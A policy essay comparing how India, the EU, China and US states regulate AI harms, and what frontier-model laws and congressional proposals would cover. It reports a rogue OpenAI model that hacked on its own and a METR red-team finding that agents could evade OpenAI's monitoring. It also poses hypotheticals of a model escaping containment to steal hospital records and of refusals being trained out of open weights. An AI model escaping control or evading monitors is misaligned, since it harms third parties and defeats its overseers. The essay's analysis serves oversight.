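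The four jurisdictions have adopted these tools unevenly. According to a Kennedy School paper summarised by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, most AI frameworks start from harm to individuals, and China's is the exception. That is roughly true of how they treat dependence, but China also counts political dissent as a social harm.

| Harm | India | European Union | China | US states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
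| Lost trust in evidence | Platforms label realistic fakes, with error-prone detection | Providers mark files, but platforms need not show viewers the marks | Providers and platforms both label | California requires marks now and platform notices from January 2027 |
| Dependence | No specific duty | Liability only for medically recognised injury | Ban on inducing dependence, plus safety assessments | Mostly protection for minors; state lawsuits |
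| Group discrimination | Existing law, with no duty to test software | Testing duties from December 2027 | Data protection law requires fair automated decisions | New York requires audits; Colorado requires notices from 2027 |
| Mass persuasion | Ban on deceptive depictions; lawful argument untouched | Risk assessments by the largest platforms | State control of political content | Courts have blocked several election deepfake laws |
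| Mass fraud | Criminal law and fast removal | Criminal law and removal by platforms | Traceable labels and removal campaigns | Federal and state consumer law |

#### Where output rules do well

Takedowns work well against fraud because the harm comes from many separate items, each of which someone can find and the law already forbids. Suppose a fake investment advertisement with a celebrity's cloned voice reaches 10,000 people an hour, and one in 10,000 loses $2,000, so the public loses $2,000 an hour. If a platform removes the advertisement three hours after an official notice, as India now requires, instead of 36, the public saves $66,000. Takedowns suit intimate deepfakes for the same reason, except when software produces them faster than people can report them, as Grok did.

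Marks are also the best available tool against lost trust in evidence, though a limited one. The label experiments suggest that labelling some fakes may make viewers more likely to believe unlabelled ones, so notices on fakes may not help much. Proving that real files are genuine seems more promising, because it counters politicians who dismiss real footage as fake. California's rule that cameras must be able to record a photograph's origin from 2028 is therefore better suited to this harm than its rule on AI generators. Conduct rules can do little about it, because no particular company causes people to stop believing what they see.

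#### Where the harm is in the pattern

Discrimination and dependence are different, because removing individual items would not reduce the total. In the hiring example, the software rejected 4,200 women, of whom about 200 would have reached an interview at the men's rate. Any particular woman therefore had about a 5% chance of being one of the 200, much lower than the chatbot user's 20%. But the employer can compare the two selection rates, and US discrimination law lets a group rely on such figures. The table therefore rates deployment duties and audits highly here, provided that somebody must act on the results. New York's law does not require anyone to act, and its record is poor.

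Mass persuasion is the hardest of the five. If a chatbot with 10 million users describes one party slightly more warmly, and one user in 500 votes differently as a result, 20,000 votes change, even though every answer is a lawful opinion. A takedown rule could prevent this only if officials decided which opinions were acceptable. A duty to test for slant and publish the results is less dangerous, and outside researchers can check the results by asking the same questions about each party from ordinary accounts. They would miss slant that appears only in conversations with particular users.

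Ordinary conduct rules can still apply to some persuasion because of how it reaches people. Yu and colleagues describe a lawsuit by the League of Women Voters of New Hampshire over automated calls that allegedly used AI to imitate Joe Biden's voice. The claim relied on a federal statute that restricts automated calls, so the court did not need a law about political lies.

Some diffuse harms fall outside both approaches. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reports that unequal access to AI was the diffuse harm its participants discussed most, and that they were particularly concerned about rural communities, students, older people and small businesses. Nobody commits this harm, so a government has to respond with training and access programmes.

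### Making conduct rules work

Conduct rules look strongest against dependence and discrimination, but critics object that the cause of these harms is uncertain, the duties are vague and enforcement requires surveillance. Each is a serious objection to the rules as legislatures have written them.

#### Uncertain cause

Curl and Rozenshtein observe that heavy use and addiction are easy to confuse, and that platforms often have sole control of the data that would help distinguish them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) warns that every reported total is a minimum because no system tracks AI harms.

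A legislature could require the largest services to keep a random group of users on the old version after a major change and report how dependence differs between the two groups. The workload looks manageable, since OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT. The comparison group matters most because hours of use alone cannot show what the service caused.

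Dependence may take months to develop, so the old version would have to stay available for that long, which costs money and delays improvements for some users. About one harmless update in 40 would also show a statistically significant rise by chance, so a rise should lead to a second trial before a penalty.

#### Vague duties

China forbids providers to induce dependence but sets no rate of dependence at which a service breaks the rule. Testing would allow a more precise duty. A regulator could choose the questionnaire, require a trial of at least 13,800 people per group and order a company to investigate any rise of half a percentage point. Smuha credits environmental standards with this benefit because they gave Europe common ways to measure impact.

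Even a precise measure can mislead, because a company could train its chatbot to discourage the particular habits the questionnaire asks about while keeping people just as attached. An outside body would therefore need to change the questions from time to time. It would also need to run the survey itself, because companies that pay their own assessors tend to get lenient ones.

The legislature could also make it an offence to release a new version without a trial. Wilf-Townsend notes that liability becomes much easier to establish when a statute attaches it to using a forbidden tool, regardless of what happened to each person. Similarly, an inspector would have to prove only that a company released a new version to 10 million people without a comparison group, not that anyone became dependent.

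#### Surveillance

A duty to notice each dependent user pushes a company to study everyone's conversations. A trial instead needs answers from 27,600 people who have agreed to take part, and the regulator needs only the size of each group and the share who are dependent. Nobody has to scan a user's messages or call his family. But the most dependent users may decline to answer, or may not recognise their own dependence. If they refuse equally often in both groups, the trial would underestimate the change in dependence but should still show its direction.

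This kind of reporting protects the population but does not help a particular person in crisis, so it could not replace a rule that a chatbot must respond to someone who talks about suicide.

Independent researchers could check the company's figures. The EU already lets approved academics apply for internal data from the largest platforms, and legislators could extend this access to chatbot trials. Researchers would need the version each participant received, the hours of use and the questionnaire answers, but not the conversations, which are very hard to make anonymous. They could then repeat the calculation and look for effects that an average hides, such as a version that leaves most adults unaffected but doubles dependence among people who live alone.

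## What each approach implies for frontier models

A regulator can ask a companion service to compare two versions of its chatbot because both have users. A frontier lab may run its most capable model for months before anyone outside the company uses it. During those months there are no outside users to survey and no published content to label, so many rules that work for companion services and hiring software do not apply to the model.

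### Models, uses and conduct

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, distinguished three approaches in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a May 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Under *model-level* regulation, the government formally oversees and approves frontier models. Ball's example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. *Use-level* regulation, which Ball sees as the EU's choice, sets rules for AI in settings such as classrooms, police departments and insurance companies. *Conduct-level* regulation, which he favours, treats fraud as fraud whatever tool the fraudster used. Under this approach, legislators update existing law only where it is too burdensome or misses a new crime.

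Ball uses "conduct" to mean anybody's behaviour, whereas a conduct rule imposes duties on the companies that build or use AI. He favours an approach more clearly called "general law", which India's 2025 guidelines come close to.

Ball criticizes use-level rules by pointing to the AI Act's ban on using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. At its launch, GPT-4o guessed an OpenAI researcher's mood through a phone camera, and Ball wonders whether the ban makes ChatGPT unlawful in European schools. That goes too far, because nobody sells a general assistant for inferring emotions. But he is right that the ban puts teachers in an odd position, since a teacher may judge from a pupil's face that he is upset but would probably break the ban by asking ChatGPT.

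Ball was answering Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who had argued that rules based on use or risk often spread further than rules aimed at a technology. A commenter under the post, apparently Hammond, agreed with him about the EU but said Ball's argument did not affect the case for using *compute*, the amount of calculation needed to train a model, to pick out a few frontier labs for oversight. Ball did not object to the federal reporting requirement at the time for models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about whether the government should go beyond reporting and approve models.

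### The case for regulating only uses

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, compares AI to a hammer in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. The firm argues that duties on developers do not protect consumers directly, because a criminal who commits fraud with AI is just as guilty whether or not the developer filed any paperwork. It adds that the paperwork burdens small companies most.

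According to a summary by AI Radar, a February 2026 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum argued that licences would burden companies that obey the law while others ignored it. Anyone can copy a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, at almost no cost, the article said. It proposed sorting deployments by risk and imposing stricter duties on the riskier ones.

Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng's comparison of a model to an electric motor. The same motor can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and it makes more sense to regulate those products than the motor. The post also draws on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that safety is not a property of a model. A model that drafts a polite email asking a customer to confirm her address can draft the same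 email for a swindler, and the text doesn't show whether the email is fraudulent.

Rules on use can also stay relevant as the technology changes. Tech Policy Press cites HIPAA, the 1996 American health-privacy law, which governs AI tools in hospitals because it protects patients' data whatever software handles them. Rules based on tests before release may become outdated sooner. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that no test can cover every task, tool and setting, including tools that do not exist yet, and proposes continuous checks in real use, much as society supervises drivers and doctors.

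These arguments are convincing for a pharmacy chatbot or a hiring tool, but they all assume that someone chooses a use and that the harm follows from that choice. In July 2026, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on a bill that two congressmen proposed after a rogue OpenAI model carried out a hack on its own. To cover that hack, a rule on uses would have had to count a model acting against its developer's wishes as a use.

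### Why Leicht would not govern AI as a product

Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* objects to any regime that judges AI mainly by its outputs and effects. Regulators ask whether a self-driving car is safer than a human driver, or an e-cigarette healthier than an ordinary one. That comparison works when the new product resembles the old one. But a model that explains chemistry well to schoolchildren also explains it well to criminals, and product rules count the harm without providing a way to weigh it against the benefit. Each interest group lobbies against the harm it knows, and the developer ends up facing a patchwork of rules.

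He adds that the division between a careless user and a negligent manufacturer breaks down as AI systems act more independently. An agent may serve many people at once or follow instructions too vague to make anyone responsible for a particular act. Product rules also fail to address harm that builds up across many products, as with teenagers and smartphones, where no single launch caused the damage. He thinks they also fail to address the two most serious risks. A company that feels forced by a race to release an unsafe product may accept the penalty, and product rules do not cover a model that the company only uses internally.

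Leicht would regulate the inputs instead, through private oversight bodies, policy on who controls data and compute, and transparency duties and other rules for the companies that build frontier models. He accepts that this approach would not prevent some scams, job losses and crimes.

He is right about internal models, but most of that sacrifice looks unnecessary. Requiring platforms to remove fraudulent advertisements, or employers to compare the selection rates of men and women, places almost no burden on a frontier lab and does not slow any research. His argument that political capital is limited is better, but the EU adopted its nudification ban while postponing its high-risk duties, so a legislature can evidently adopt a narrow rule while retreating from a broad one.

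### The case for duties on the developer

Supporters of developer duties point out that the company holds the evidence, as it does with hiring software. Only the lab can see what an unreleased model does in testing, how staff use it and how well the company guards its weights. Unless the law requires the lab to report these things, outsiders may learn of them only after an accident.

Competition is another reason to make testing a legal duty. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that even if most frontier companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. A lab that spends two months on tests loses ground to one that skips them, and requiring both to test removes that disadvantage.

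Legislators also have to act before they know how large the risks are. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), calls this an evidence dilemma, because an early law may entrench measures that do not work and a late one leaves people exposed. A duty to test, record and report produces evidence about the risks, and would be less of a burden than a ban if the fears proved wrong.

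The duties can also be narrow, which answers Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about small companies. California's main duties apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such thresholds are weak because they measure spending rather than what a model can do. If better methods let a smaller company reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute, it would be exempt from the main duties even though its model would be equally dangerous.

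### A hacking model that stays in the lab

Suppose a lab trains a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than any human team. The lab decides the model is too dangerous to sell and uses it only to test its own network and write research code. In the third week, a copy escapes its test environment, enters the servers of a company that supplies software to hospitals, and copies 100,000 patient records. Engineers notice two days later and shut it down.

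Output rules do not help. The lab published nothing, and the stolen records are genuine, so there is nothing to mark or label. A takedown would matter only if the records appeared online.

The rules on deployment do not help either, because the model made no decision about a job or a loan and there is no outside deployer. Consumer protection law requires a customer, or at least a false promise to the public about safety. The EU's new product liability rules require a product on the market.

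General law works better, but only after the break-in. The supplier could sue the lab for negligence. A prosecutor would struggle because computer-crime laws usually require intent to gain access, and nobody at the lab had that intent. No general law gave an official a reason to look at the model during the first two weeks.

### Weights that anyone can modify

Suppose another company trains a capable model that refuses to help with cyberattacks, then publishes its weights, which 200,000 people download. A student spends a few hundred dollars on extra training to remove the refusals, then posts the new version. A gang in a third country uses it to lock hospitals' computers and demand ransoms.

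A ransom attack doesn't require a forged picture or voice, so marks and labels are again irrelevant. California's rule for websites that host models will not help either, because it covers only images, audio and video. An official could order one website to remove the student's version, but other copies would remain.

The gang is an obvious target for the use-only approach because it is committing a crime. Supporters of that approach are right that licensing the developer would not make the gang more guilty. But the police may never find the gang, and the gang will not comply with a duty to assess risks. The developer could have tested how cheaply someone could remove the model's refusals before publishing it. A duty that starts with the first complaint would come too late, because nobody can recall the copies.

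### What the existing developer laws cover

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order its provider to restrict or withdraw it.

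These duties apply only when a company puts a model on the EU market. The Act's preamble exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as the model is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. The lab with the hacking model could rely on that exemption until its model took the hospital records.

Even for models on the market, the reporting duty is uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two incidents from 2026, one in May involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and the other a breach in June of a health portal that Australia's government runs. OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about the RubyGems incident and has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the duty is unclear. It recommends reading the law more broadly and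 strengthening incentives for voluntary reports.

For the released weights, the EU's duties apply to the original company, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk. The duties probably do not apply to the student, because under the Commission's guidelines someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

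California's frontier law, SB 53, covers models that stay inside the company. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, including from internal use, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments of that risk. The law also protects employees who report dangers. So the state should have known something about the hacking model before it escaped.

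It is less clear whether the lab would have to report the escape. SB 53's critical incidents mostly involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A theft of 100,000 records that injures nobody could fall outside these categories. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the state has no power to stop a model.

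Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law because companies design their own risk management and public bodies check their claims. They concede that California still has to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act also sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

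In China, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a model used only in-house needs no filing. Publishing weights for download probably doesn't require one either, because the rule applies to services, but anyone who built a public chatbot on a version of the downloaded model would have to file. The tests mostly cover what a model says, so a model could pass them and still be highly capable of hacking.

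India does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, assess its internal use or guard its weights. Its IT Act punishes computer break-ins, and organisations must report cyberattacks to a national response team within six hours. An Indian agency would first learn of either model when a hospital reported an attack. An Indian legislature could not fix this alone because the labs closest to the frontier are abroad, so India's protection from an accident inside a San Francisco lab depends largely on American law.

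| Rule | Hacking model kept in-house | Released weights that others modify |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and labels | Nothing published to mark | Irrelevant to a ransom attack |
| Takedowns | Only if stolen records appear online | Can remove one copy of the modified model |
| Deployment duties | No decision about a person, no outside deployer | The gang ignores them |
| Consumer and product law | No customer or product | Weak: the download was free |
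| General law (India's main tool) | The supplier can sue; a crime is hard to prove | The police can charge the gang if they find it |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Probably exempt until people's rights are affected | The developer must test before release; the student owes nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Framework and risk summaries cover it; the theft may not be reportable | The developer must publish its framework and a report on the model |
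| China's filing system | No public service to file | Only public services built on the model must file |

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress have put forward three serious proposals on frontier models, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

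| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Rep. Maloy (Republican) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What the developer must meet | Government safety standards | Approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

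The SAFE AI Act would handle the in-house case best, because evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so the hospital supplier would not need to prove carelessness. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies to release, so it would cover the published weights but not, by itself, a model that never leaves the lab.

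SAFE is also the only proposal that deals directly with *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve AI without human involvement. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could make companies set limits on how fast capabilities grow and keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Their main criticism is that, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, most other measures would begin only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028.

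None of the three would override stronger state laws. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". This is a marked change from July, when the original FRONTIER Act aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Preserving those laws also conflicts with the administration's campaign to strike down state AI laws.

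Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but any bill still needs President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects a veto, and Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, who thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. Meanwhile, Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

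### Amodei's plan

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. He believes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But he also believes the industry has to slow down enough to steer (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

Under his plan, companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs. A legal "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, for example through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors. The government would also moderate how fast capabilities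 advance across the industry.

The testing principle has the widest reach, because the government could block internal training runs as well as releases if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, a newsletter on the AI business, calls this combination "close to a license to train". He also reports that Amodei had considered capping research compute, but now prefers to block models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Capability thresholds avoid the weakness of spending thresholds, and tying them to safeguards rewards companies for better protections, but this approach requires reliable measurement of capability.

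Anthropic had asked for much less six weeks earlier. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft that would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls a catastrophe. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. The hospital records break-in would probably not have met the draft's standard for blocking a model, since nobody could have called the danger imminent beforehand and the damage would probably have been far below $1 billion.

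In the November essay, Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both positions but calls Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate. He would let federal law override state law on content labels, deepfakes and child safety, but not on frontier models. The United States would then have uniform rules for AI outputs, while developers' duties would vary by state.

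Anthropic has adopted some of the plan voluntarily. It now waits 14 days before a new model may help with research on better models, and it has delayed training its next model from November to January. According to Parekh, OpenAI's leaders also called for shared limits on AI capabilities hours after Amodei's essay appeared, but they proposed no role for government and no means of enforcement. Neither company's steps bind its competitors, which is the problem Amodei says legislation must solve.

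### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei's template for outside evaluators is bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. An evaluator with an employee's access could have seen the hacking model in its first week, read the test results and asked how the lab confined it. An annual audit would probably have missed the episode, which lasted three weeks.

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun the practice without a law requiring it. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, and it can ask them to redact confidential material and to delay publication.

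In an earlier exercise, such access led OpenAI to change its conduct. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October, describes how two outside researchers spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and discovered that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models. This is one case at a company that volunteered, but the change in conduct is clearer than anything the published hiring audits in New York have produced.

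Companies that volunteer for monitoring can also withdraw. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) therefore calls for legislation to require independent monitors at every company. Bank examiners are public employees with legal powers, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Anthropic's October draft would have let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but X's change of auditors under the Digital Services Act shows that a company can look for a more accommodating firm. The SAFE AI Act avoids that problem by using government staff, if the government can hire enough people who understand the models. Even then, access is not enough, since examiners worked inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it.

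### Could a safeguard duty cover dangerous capabilities?

The EU's nudification ban forbids a specific output and requires adequate protection against it. A legislature could write a similar duty for abilities such as breaking into well-defended networks without human direction, or guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon. SB 53 already lists dangers of this kind, so drafters could build on its list.

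Copying the wording of the nudification ban would not work because the ban applies when a provider puts a system on the market, so it would miss a model used only in-house. The duty would have to begin when the lab finishes training a model or first uses it internally.

The ban also exempts a general-purpose system if users can get the forbidden result only through significant technical modification. That is fair for pictures, but it would also exempt the company that published its weights, because the student had to retrain the model. For dangerous abilities, an inspector should assume that someone will remove the model's refusals and assess what it can do without them. A developer that could not show that the model would still be safe would have to keep the weights private.

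Finally, a low failure rate is less reassuring for frontier models. Suppose inspectors try 3,000 times to get forbidden help from a hosted model and fail every time. They can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. If 100,000 people made similar attempts, up to about 100 could succeed. A hundred fake nudes would harm a hundred people, but a single good set of instructions for making a pathogen could harm far more. Refusals alone would therefore rarely be adequate, and the duty would need to include protections that do not depend on them, such as checks on who may use the capability.

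For a model inside the lab, the protections would be containment, monitoring and a reliable way to stop it. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill that followed the OpenAI hack would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. An inspector can choose when to test this ability and time the response.

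The strongest objection is Leicht's point that useful and harmful abilities are often the same. A hospital's security team needs a model that finds flaws, and a duty that banned this ability would leave the team without it. A duty to control access avoids most of this problem, because the company could offer the ability to verified defenders. It would still burden people who rely on open weights, including researchers and small firms abroad who cannot get verified. No American or European duty would bind a developer elsewhere who published an equally capable model.

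### Institutions and resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think this debate gives too much weight to the models. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* came out on 10 November, before Amodei's plan, but it disputes the assumption behind proposals of that kind. They accept that AI is transformative, will keep improving quickly and may automate much AI research. They do not assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they expect most of the effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. They want governments to reform institutions, and consider society's resilience, its ability to absorb attacks and mistakes, the most neglected defence.

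Resilience is most valuable for the released weights, because nobody can withdraw the model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use software with a flaw that the student's version can exploit, and attackers break into 1% of the unprotected hospitals each day. If the hospitals install the repair at a steady rate over 30 days, attackers get into nearly 140 of them, compared with about 15 if installation takes three days. Faster repair helps equally whether the attackers used an American model, a Chinese one or no AI at all, and a government can pay for it without deciding which forecasts about AI are right.

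Faster repairs do not replace duties on developers. They would not have revealed that the lab's hacking model existed, and some flaws cannot be repaired until somebody discovers them. Biological threats are harder still, because vaccines take months to make and distribute, and a hospital cannot protect its patients from a new pathogen in three days. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have the better argument for harms that a society can repair as they occur, while Amodei and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have the better argument for harms that a society would have to prevent.
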